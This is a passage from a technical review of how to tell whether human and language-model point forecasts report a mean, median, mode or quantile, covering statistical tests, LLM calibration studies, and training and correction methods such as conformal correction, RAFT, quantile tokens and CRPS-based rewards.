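*Interpretation of point forecasts with unknown directive* (Schmidt, Katzfuss and Gneiting, 2015) points out another problem with inferring a loss function from forecasts. Many loss functions have the same statistic as their best answer, so forecasts and outcomes can at most identify the statistic, not which of those loss functions the forecaster used.

In the building job, if a model correctly reports 100 as the median, the estimate of α is 0.50 with p = 1, which suggests symmetric loss. With p = 2 the estimate is 0.21, as if overestimates were penalized almost four times as heavily as underestimates of the same size. The model may simply have followed an instruction to give the median, without weighing the two kinds of error.

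Schmidt and colleagues therefore estimate the level of the reported quantile, allowing it to vary with circumstances. They applied this method to the US Federal Reserve's "Greenbook" forecasts of economic growth from 1969 to 2012. The forecasts made at the end of each quarter for the next one fit a constant quantile level of 0.59, with a standard error of 0.04. Forecasts made in the middle of the quarter fit a level that rose with the forecast, but did not fit a constant level well. Under the fitted formula, a forecast of zero growth was the 0.46 quantile, and a forecast of 6% growth was the 0.71 quantile.

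The staff may have reported higher quantiles when they expected a boom. But their forecasts would show the same pattern if they had always reported medians and overestimated the size of booms.

A weather model produced a similar pattern. Schmidt and colleagues used 2,192 daily rainfall forecasts for London to estimate the level of the *expectile*, a statistic that generalizes the mean as a quantile generalizes the median. The level rose steeply with the amount of rain forecast. People tune such models, but nothing in the simulation itself sets which statistic it reports, so the estimated level may only describe the model's errors, and the same may be true of levels estimated for language models.

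### Testing for the mean, median or mode

*Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency* (Dimitriadis, Patton and Schmidt, 2019) tests whether forecasts could be means, medians or modes. If the forecasts are means, their errors should average zero, and if they are medians, outcomes should fall above and below them equally often. Whichever property applies should hold separately for high forecasts and for low ones.

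The mode is harder to check because no exact test exists for it. Dimitriadis and colleagues use an approximation: a smooth distribution is flat at its peak, so outcomes slightly above the mode should be about as common as outcomes slightly below it. Their test gives most weight to outcomes near the forecast, within a window that narrows as the record grows. Because this discards much of the data, halving the uncertainty takes at least 11 times as many forecasts for the mode, compared with four times as many for the mean or median.

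The tests used 3,916 answers to a New York Federal Reserve survey that asked people what their annual earnings would be in four months. A low p-value in the table is evidence that people were not reporting the statistic being tested.

| Check | Mean | Median | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors alone | 0.008 | 0.401 | 0.737 |
| Errors and their relation to the forecast | 0.014 | below 0.001 | 0.768 |

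The first row shows that a simple count would not have ruled out the median. Only the mode passed both checks, and Dimitriadis and colleagues conclude that people reported the most likely outcome. However, the test for the mode is the weakest of the three. People who just wrote down their current pay would probably pass it if most people's pay stays the same for four months.

No statistic fit the forecasts of people under 40 with below-median incomes. These respondents probably had wrong beliefs about their future earnings, and reinterpreting their answers can't correct those beliefs.

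The Greenbook forecasts were consistent with reporting the mean but not the mode. They were consistent with reporting the median when compared with the latest revised growth figures, but not when compared with early figures. Federal Reserve staff typically describe these forecasts as modes, so the statistic forecasters say they report may differ from the one their record suggests.

### Why symmetric series can't separate them

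The mean, median and mode of a symmetric bell curve are equal, so no amount of data can show which one a forecaster meant. When Dimitriadis and colleagues simulated 2,000 forecasts of a symmetric series, their 90% confidence sets included each of the three statistics, and every mixture of them, about 90% of the time, as they should, since all of them describe the same forecast.

Real data can have the same problem. The researchers took each day's exchange rate as the forecast for the next day, over 5,265 trading days. For the euro against the yen and the Australian dollar, this forecast passed as a mean but not as a median or mode. For the euro against the US dollar, it passed as all three.

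Skewed data don't always identify the reported statistic either, because if every distribution has the same shape, one statistic can be a fixed mixture of the others. The building job's mode is 37 days and its mean is 165, so a model that always reported the midpoint between them would answer 101, almost exactly the median. This is another reason to ask about quantities with different amounts of skew. Asking for the logarithms of lognormal quantities would remove the skew altogether.

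### Forecasters' own distributions

Some surveys ask forecasters for their probabilities as well as a single prediction. Researchers can then compare the prediction with the mean, median and mode of the forecaster's own stated distribution, without assuming that the forecaster's beliefs are right.

Engelberg and colleagues did this for professional forecasters' predictions of US output growth and inflation. Most predictions were close to the centre of the forecaster's own distribution. When a prediction differed from the centre, it usually gave a more favourable view of the economy than the distribution did. Forecasters who gave favourable predictions in one survey tended to do so again in later ones, so the differences weren't just careless slips. Engelberg and colleagues recommended that such surveys ask for probabilities instead of point forecasts.

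This is more direct evidence about faithfulness than an implied loss is. It doesn't contradict the earlier finding that forecasters predicted too little growth, because a forecaster can have a pessimistic distribution and still report a number from its more optimistic side. That finding also concerned nominal growth, which includes inflation, and an optimistic inflation forecast is usually low.

Researchers could make the same comparison for language models, for example with the means and quantiles in Vivalt's study. Agreement would show that the two are consistent, but not that either is faithful.

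### GPT-4o's stock-return forecasts

In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o five to ten years of monthly returns for an unnamed stock in each of 500 cases. They asked the model what return it expected the next month. They also asked for a low value that the return had a 1-in-10 chance of falling below and a high value that it had a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding. GPT-4o gave usable answers in 485 cases.

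| | GPT-4o | Past returns in the prompt | Actual next month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 2.0% | 1.38% | 1.12% |
| Returns inside the 80% interval | 69.3% | 78.0% | – |
| Returns above the high value | 19.3% | – | – |
| Returns below the low value | 11.4% | – | – |

GPT-4o probably didn't give the median or mode in place of the mean. Individual stocks occasionally have very large gains, which usually put the mean above the median and mode, so giving either of those would have made its forecasts too low, but they were too high compared with past returns. The gap between the forecasts and the actual returns was not statistically significant in this sample, although it was in an earlier run with 10,000 prompts.

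Counting how many actual returns fell below the expected-return forecasts would have been little use here. The forecasts exceeded past averages by 0.62 percentage points, while the spread of past returns implies a standard deviation of nearly 10 points. If returns followed a bell curve, a 0.62-point shift would change the share of outcomes below the forecast by only about 2.6 percentage points. Detecting that change reliably would take about 3,000 independent forecasts, but these cases came from only 50 different months.

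The high values have a much clearer error. They were supposed to be 90th percentiles, but only 80.7% of returns fell at or below them. Under the implied-loss method, GPT-4o behaved as if underestimates were about four times as bad as overestimates, while the ratio for a 90th percentile is nine. The low values were close to correct 10th percentiles.

GPT-4o may have had the right distribution and reported roughly its 81st percentile, or it may have underestimated the chance of large gains and faithfully reported the 90th percentile of its own distribution. Chen and colleagues favour the second explanation, that it underestimated the skewness of returns. In support, they found that GPT-4o widened its intervals when asked for higher confidence levels, but the upper bounds remained too low. However, these results come from the numbers GPT-4o stated, so they can't rule out a reporting error.

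Another experiment gives a stronger reason to doubt that GPT-4o's beliefs are correct. Chen and colleagues gave it charts of the past year's performance, showing either prices or monthly returns. Its return forecasts were 1.76 percentage points higher with the return charts, a difference nearly three times the optimism in the main test. Both charts showed the same history, so the two sets of forecasts can't both be correct means. Someone using a formal test that assumes correct beliefs could mistake this sensitivity to the chart for a choice of statistic.

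Chen and colleagues didn't estimate an implied loss or test whether the forecasts matched the mean, median or mode. *Asymmetric loss functions and the rationality of expected stock returns* (Aretz, Bartram and Pope, 2011) examined whether asymmetric loss could explain individual human forecasters' predictions for the S&P 500, a US share index.

### Controlled time series

Simulated data let researchers check beliefs more closely, because they know the process that generated the numbers. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, used the process

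x_t = μ + ρx_(t−1) + ε_t,

where ρ sets how strongly each value depends on the one before and ε is a random shock from a bell curve. The models saw a chart of 40 past values and forecast the next two, then saw one more value and forecast again. The researchers calculated the ρ implied by these forecasts and compared it with the true one.

Of six models that are now old, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash forecast as if the series were more persistent than it was. The larger GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro came close to the true persistence.

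Because the shocks are symmetric, the correct mean, median and mode of the next value are all μ + ρx_t, so the errors can't come from confusing those statistics. The errors also don't look like a fixed safety margin, because their direction depends on the last value. Suppose μ is 0, ρ is 0.5 and the shocks have a standard deviation of 5. After a value of 10, the correct forecast is 5, but a model that uses 0.8 for ρ answers 8, the 73rd percentile of the correct distribution. After −10, it answers −8, the 27th percentile.

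With equal numbers of highs and lows like these, half the outcomes would still fall below the forecasts, so a simple count would not reveal the problem. Comparing high forecasts with low ones would reveal it, but the result might look like a quantile level that rises with the forecast, as in the Greenbook data. Here the researcher knows that the correct centre is 5 or −5, so a wrong belief about persistence is a much better explanation than a changing choice of statistic.

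GPT-4o made a related error in simulations by Chen and colleagues. They gave it 12 months of artificial market returns and asked whether the market would rise, fall or stay the same over the next six months. The latest return had nearly the same influence on its answer whether returns tended to continue or to reverse. The regression weight on that return was 6.6 when the correlation between successive months was 0.9, and 5.9 when the correlation was −0.9.

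Bini and colleagues' design would test which statistic a model reports if it used skewed shocks instead of bell-curve ones. If the prompt stated the whole process, the mean, median and mode of the next value would be known and different. If the prompt showed only past values, the researcher could estimate the model's implied ρ from how its forecasts responded to the latest value, then check which statistic best matched the remaining gap. That check would still depend on the model having learned the right shape for the shocks.

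## Corrections and training for the requested statistic

Whether a repair works can help show if a wrong number came from a wrong belief or an unfaithful report. Models A and B in the first section both answered 196 days when asked for the 90th percentile of the building job, which should have been 360. Sampling many durations from each model and calculating the 90th percentile would fix Model A's answer, if its samples matched its belief, but not Model B's. Records of past jobs would help Model B, whereas Model A already has the right distribution. Multiplying every answer by 1.84, a factor calculated from past outcomes, would fix both answers, so it wouldn't show which problem a model had.

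### Conformal correction

*Split-conformal correction* is a repair of that last kind. It adjusts a model's intervals using the model's errors on held-out questions, whose answers the researcher knows. Epstein and colleagues used a version with three steps.

1. Score each held-out question by how far the true value lies outside the interval. The score is the larger of (lower bound − outcome) and (outcome − upper bound), so it is negative if the outcome is inside.
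2. Sort the n scores and take the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where 1 − α is the requested level.
3. Subtract that score from the lower bound of every new interval and add it to the upper bound.

Suppose a model has given 80% intervals for nine building jobs that have since finished.

| Interval (days) | Actual duration | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 40–90 | 70 | −20 |
| 70–140 | 82 | −12 |
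| 80–160 | 150 | −10 |
| 60–120 | 115 | −5 |
| 50–100 | 42 | 8 |
| 30–80 | 95 | 15 |
| 100–200 | 222 | 22 |
| 20–60 | 90 | 30 |
| 45–95 | 155 | 60 |

Only four of the nine intervals contained the outcome. The position is 0.8 × 10 = 8, and the eighth score is 30, so the correction widens each new interval by 30 days on both sides. An interval of 50 to 120 days becomes 20 to 150.

This gives 80% coverage because a tenth job from the same source is equally likely to hold any rank among the ten scores. It therefore has an 80% chance of having one of the eight lowest scores, which puts its outcome inside the widened interval. The argument assumes that the new job is *exchangeable* with the old ones, meaning that any of the ten could equally well have been the new one. If a shortage of builders doubled the duration of every new job, this assumption would fail, and the old errors would be a poor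 guide to the new ones.

High confidence levels need a lot of data. A 99% interval requires at least 99 held-out questions. With the 500 that Epstein and colleagues used, the correction equals the fifth-largest score, so a few bad misses determine the width of every interval.

On FermiEval, the correction raised the coverage of 99% intervals from about 65% to about 99%. Very wide intervals could also reach that coverage, so the table gives the Winkler score (lower is better) before and after the correction.

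| Requested level | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o-mini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 31.0 → 21.6 | 27.9 → 20.8 | 28.9 → 23.3 |
| 95% | 63.7 → 43.6 | 55.6 → 42.7 | 59.3 → 42.6 |
| 99% | 321.9 → 122.2 | 237.6 → 109.0 | 318.6 → 125.3 |

The paper's headline figure, a 54% fall in the score, matches the result for GPT-4o-mini at the 99% level. Averaged over the three models, the score fell by 25% at the 90% level, 28% at 95% and 59% at 99%.

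If a forecaster's errors follow a bell curve, its best possible score at 99% is only 1.4 times its best possible score at 90%. GPT-4o-mini's corrected score at 99% was 5.2 times its corrected score at 90%, so it must have missed some answers by many powers of ten. The explanation that the model badly misunderstood some questions fits this result better than the slice hypothesis does, although a belief with extremely long tails could also produce it. Because the correction is the same for every question, those few misses also widened the intervals on questions the model understood well.

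The guarantee covers only the average across questions. Coverage of 99% could mean 100% on four fifths of the questions and 95% on the rest. The correction also leaves the model unchanged, so GPT-4o-mini would write the same narrow interval if asked again, and a separate program would widen it. The restored coverage therefore isn't evidence that the model now reports its own quantiles, or that it ever had a wider distribution.

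A more informative experiment would be to ask the model the same question many times and take percentiles of the bounds it gives, which is the repair that follows from the slice hypothesis. This repair uses no outcomes, so if it restored coverage, the missing tails must already have been in the model.

### Training for the mean

Training can tie a model's output to a chosen statistic. Ordinary fine-tuning on numbers doesn't, because the usual text loss ignores numerical distance. *Regression-aware fine-tuning* (RAFT), which Lukasik and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces that loss with

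(true value − Σ y × P(y))²,

where P(y) is the probability the model gives to the number y. The sum is the mean of the model's distribution, and squared error makes the mean the best answer. In use, a program computes the same sum from the token probabilities.

This loss trains only the mean of the model's distribution. If the true score is 3, a model that puts half its probability on 1 and half on 5 has zero loss, although both of its most likely answers are wrong. A median or 90th percentile from such a distribution would be meaningless.

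*TRACT* (Chiang, Lee and Lukasik, 2025) combines RAFT with written reasoning. Its loss also includes the ordinary text loss on the reasoning and the score, which does penalize the split between 1 and 5. In the first of two training stages, the model learns from reasoning written by GPT-4. It then writes its own reasoning for every training example, and the researchers start again from the original model and train it on that reasoning paired with the true scores. The second stage is needed because in use the score will follow the model's own reasoning rather than GPT-4's.

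The training data were about 100,000 texts that GPT-4 had written and scored from 1 to 5. The table shows the average correlation between Mistral-7B's scores and the reference scores across four test sets.

| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| No training, mean of the score probabilities | 0.247 |
| Ordinary training, without reasoning | 0.488 |
| Ordinary training, with reasoning | 0.557 |
| TRACT without the second stage | 0.556 |
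| RAFT | 0.623 |
| TRACT | 0.650 |

Taking the mean of the untrained model's probabilities worked badly, so the model needed a better distribution as well as a better statistic. RAFT's gains over ordinary training without reasoning were larger on unfamiliar material. Scores rose from 0.890 to 0.932 on the test set that came with the training data, and from 0.279 to 0.483 on MT Bench, a set of conversations.

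Correlation is a poor test of whether the output is a mean, because it doesn't change if a model doubles every score or adds a point to each one. Chiang and colleagues show that the scores rank and track quality better, but anyone who wants a correct mean also needs to know whether the errors average zero.

*RELISH* (Su and Lease, 2026) attaches a small network to a frozen language model to predict a number without generating text. The network starts with a learned list of numbers, updates it several times using the hidden states of all the input tokens, and converts the result into one number. Training minimizes squared error, so this method also targets the mean.

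They tested it on six datasets about sentence similarity, translation quality and code quality, with four language models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. Its correlation with the true values was 10.2% higher than RAFT's, and its root mean squared error, scaled by the range of the data, was 19.7% lower. The added network has only about 3.5 million parameters.

When the language model stays frozen, a user who asks it for a mean in words gets the same number as before RELISH was attached. Like the probes that Piskorz and colleagues trained, RELISH shows that the hidden states contain useful information about a quantity. But it is trained on true values rather than the model's own samples, so its output isn't a readout of the model's belief.

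### Training for many quantiles

*Text-to-Distribution Prediction with Quantile Tokens and Neighbor Context* describes a way to train a model to predict 99 percentiles at once. The method adds 99 special tokens to the end of the input, and a shared linear layer turns the hidden state at each of these tokens into one percentile. Each input in the training data has at least four outcomes, such as an Airbnb listing's price in different months.

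A model trained on raw outcomes with pinball loss at each level would learn the right quantiles. Some training sets, however, keep only one summary value per input, such as the median, and a model trained on them with the same loss learns the wrong distribution. Suppose a training set keeps only the median duration of five identical jobs for each building-job description. Pinball loss at the 0.9 level is lowest at the 90th percentile of these medians, so the model would learn to answer 198 days instead of 360. With 25 jobs per description it would answer about 137, and with thousands it would answer close to 100 for every percentile. Training on a single raw duration per description avoids this problem, because raw durations keep their full spread.

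Using pinball loss to train each percentile on the observed value of the same percentile has the opposite fault. At 0.9, it teaches the model to predict the 90th percentile of the observed 90th percentiles, which would be about 560 days with 25 jobs per description, by the paper's approximation. The main models therefore use the average absolute difference between predicted and observed percentiles instead. This loss targets the median of the observed percentiles, which is close to the true percentile when there are enough outcomes.

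The paper compares these losses on Airbnb prices, using Qwen3-4B.

| Training loss | Average error | CRPS skill (higher is better) | Width of 95% interval, as a share of the median price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinball on the median | 32.8% | 0.533 | 152% |
| Pinball on observed percentiles | 32.7% | 0.533 | 151% |
| Absolute difference | 26.6% | 0.468 | 3.6% |

Training on medians produced intervals 43 times as wide as those from the absolute difference, although the theory predicts that it makes intervals too narrow. This is probably because the theory assumes the description determines the price distribution. But listings with similar descriptions can have very different prices, so their medians vary a lot.

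The narrow intervals look worse as forecasts than the wide ones, which the paper calls impractical. The narrow intervals span 3.6% of the price, while the predicted percentiles are off by 27% on average, so these intervals would probably miss most prices. Training with the absolute difference seems to have taught the model how much one listing's price typically changes from month to month, but not how uncertain to be about how expensive the listing is. A 90th percentile for an unfamiliar listing has to reflect both. The pinball versions' better CRPS also suggests that the wide intervals are better forecasts, though the paper doesn't report coverage.

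A second dataset measures the time until a programming question gets an answer. Giving Qwen3-4B eight similar questions with their response times reduced its average error from 267% to 99%, and quantile tokens reduced it further to 84%. Most of the improvement came from the similar questions, which suggests that the main problem was a poor forecast rather than the way the model expressed it. Claude Sonnet 4, prompted with eight similar questions but not trained on the task, had an error of 145%, mostly because its upper percentiles were too low.

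### Reinforcement learning with scoring rules

In reinforcement learning, a model generates several answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. If the score is squared error, the expected penalty for a sampled answer p and an outcome y is

(mean of p − mean of y)² + variance of p + variance of y.

The middle term penalizes any variation among the model's answers, so training pushes them all towards the mean. The model may estimate the mean well, but its samples no longer show how uncertain the quantity is.

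Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, scored the answers as a group. They took 12 samples per question, calculated the CRPS of the whole set, and rewarded each answer by how much worse the score became without it. The table shows this calculation for their example, in which the true value is 5 and the model answered 3, 4 and 8.

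| Answer | Reward from squared error | Reward from CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −4 | 0.11 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.36 |
| 8 | −9 | 0.36 |

Squared error punishes the 8 most. CRPS ranks it level with the 4, because without it every answer would be below the true value. (The formula slightly favours narrow sets, since it counts each answer's zero distance from itself. With 12 samples, this gives the spread 11/12 of its proper weight.)

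Qwen3-4B was trained to predict the speed and memory use of computer programs and three properties of molecules. After the spread of each method's predictions was rescaled in the same way, the coverage of 90% intervals was off by an average of 3 percentage points with the CRPS reward, 15 with ordinary fine-tuning and 42 with the squared-error reward. Rescaling can't correct a model whose samples have become identical, because multiplying a spread of zero still gives zero.

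The CRPS reward also improved the mean of the samples. On one molecular dataset, FreeSolv, the root mean squared error was 2.36 with the CRPS reward, 2.56 with the squared-error reward and 2.76 with ordinary fine-tuning. A specialised model that uses the molecules' three-dimensional structure still did much better, at 1.48.

Park and colleagues found that a separate numerical output trained with pinball loss did worse than their method on program speed, with a rank correlation of 0.58 compared with 0.66. But a similar output trained with squared error reached only 0.23, so pinball loss may still have improved that design.

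CRPS helped much less in a second study, *GPU Forecasters*. Khan, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B to predict how much a rewritten program would speed up a task on a graphics chip. The model wrote a probability for each of eight ranges of speed-up. Every reward included a point for choosing the correct range, and two of the rewards also included a score for the probabilities.

| Reward | Change in calibration error (0.441 before) | Change in forecast error (0.643 before) |
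|---|---|---|
| Correct range only | −0.031 | +0.118 |
| Correct range and CRPS | −0.025 | +0.100 |
| Correct range and Brier score | −0.106 | +0.130 |

Adding CRPS improved calibration no more than rewarding correct choices alone did. One reason may be that CRPS penalizes near misses only lightly. A model that puts all its probability on the range next to the right one loses a seventh of a point under this CRPS and a full point under the Brier score. The calibration measure checks only whether the chosen range was exactly right, so it suits the Brier score better.

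Forecast error rose under all three rewards. Khan and colleagues calculated it as the absolute error of the most likely range, although the median range would suit that measure better. So the rise doesn't show that the whole distributions became less accurate.

Rewards based on single outcomes are also noisy. If a job finishes in 80 days, a correct 90th percentile of 360 days gets a larger pinball loss than an answer of 196 days. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tested the effect of such noise on probability forecasts. The true probabilities were known and lay between 25% and 75%, but the model was trained only on random yes-or-no outcomes drawn with those probabilities. One training run did nearly as well as training on the exact probabilities, while another did little better than training without useful feedback. For real events, Levy then used prediction-market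 prices as the target, which removes much of the noise but teaches the model to report the market's probability.

No published study appears to have asked a model for a named percentile and used pinball loss at that level as the reward. Such a study could train on requests for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles and test on the 75th. A model that had learned what a percentile is should do well on the 75th, but one that had learned three separate adjustments might not.

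### Calculating the distribution outside the model

A program can also build the distribution from smaller judgements, so that the model never states a quantile. In *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the language model assesses each piece of evidence separately. For a numerical question, it gives the value that the evidence points to and rates how strong the evidence is, and the program converts that rating into a standard deviation. The program then combines the values and standard deviations with a starting estimate, the *prior*, which comes from historical data where possible.

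The calculation weights each value by one over its squared standard deviation. Suppose the prior for a building job is 100 days with a standard deviation of 40, and a site report suggests 140 days with the same standard deviation. The combined distribution is a bell curve with mean 120 and standard deviation 28. Its 75th percentile is 139 and its 90th is 156, and any other quantile can be calculated in one line.

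Those quantiles are exact for the calculated distribution, which may not match the model's own probabilities. The bell curve is also symmetric, so a skewed quantity would need the same calculation on its logarithm. In this basic form, the calculation doesn't widen the distribution when sources disagree. If the report's estimate had been 240 days, the mean would be 170 days and the standard deviation would still be 28.

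Chen and colleagues compared this with having the model read all the evidence at once and then give an estimate and a range. The table shows a normalised CRPS, where lower is better.

| Model | All evidence at once | LEAP |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.259 | 0.258 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.492 | 0.142 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.243 | 0.161 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.541 | 0.020 |
| Grok 4.20 Fast | 0.128 | 0.117 |

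Both methods used the same evidence, so the gains could mean that the models lost information when they combined it themselves. But LEAP also had the prior. Where the prior came from historical data, LEAP discarded any value more than four standard deviations away, which catches errors such as mixed-up units. The 96% improvement for GPT-5.4-mini looks more like the removal of a few huge errors than better judgement throughout. In a separate test on a subset of questions, LEAP without its prior had a slightly lower overall score than the ordinary method. Giving the ordinary method the same prior closed about 30% of the gap, but that comparison didn't report CRPS for numerical questions.

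The forecasting company Mantic uses a related design, described in March 2026 in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*. The model chooses several scenarios for when an event might happen and gives each a curve and a weight, which a program uses to calculate the probability that the event happens before a deadline. Training gpt-oss-120b with a Brier reward on about 10,000 such questions raised its score from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect forecasts score 100. Without the research summaries and the curve-building tools, training added only about 3 points. The same curves could supply a median date or a 90th percentile, but the reward scored them only at the deadline, so those quantiles may be inaccurate.

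### What each method needs

| Method | Known outcomes | Access to the model | Statistics available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal correction | Yes | Written answers | One interval level per correction |
| RAFT and TRACT | Yes | Weights and token probabilities | Mean |
| RELISH | Yes | Hidden states | Mean |
| Quantile tokens | Several per input | Weights | 99 percentiles |
| Quantile probes | No | Hidden states, and samples for training | Percentiles chosen before training |
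| CRPS reward | Yes | Weights, and samples for every question | Any, from the samples |
| LEAP | No, but past data help | Written answers about each piece of evidence | Any, from a bell curve |
| Repeated sampling alone | No | Many written answers | Any, from the samples |

A user who asks for a different statistic each time needs a method that produces a whole distribution. RAFT and RELISH would need retraining with another loss before they could give a 90th percentile. Quantile tokens cover most requests, but averaging the 99 percentiles underestimates the mean of a skewed quantity because it leaves out the extreme upper tail. For the building job, this average is about 157 days instead of 165.

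People who use a commercial chatbot usually see only its written answers, so of these methods they can use only conformal correction, LEAP and repeated sampling. They can also combine sampling with conformal correction by applying the correction to intervals calculated from the samples. A researcher could store a model's samples for several hundred questions with known outcomes, then use them to calculate a correction for whatever interval level a user requests. The mean would need a different correction, such as subtracting the average past error.
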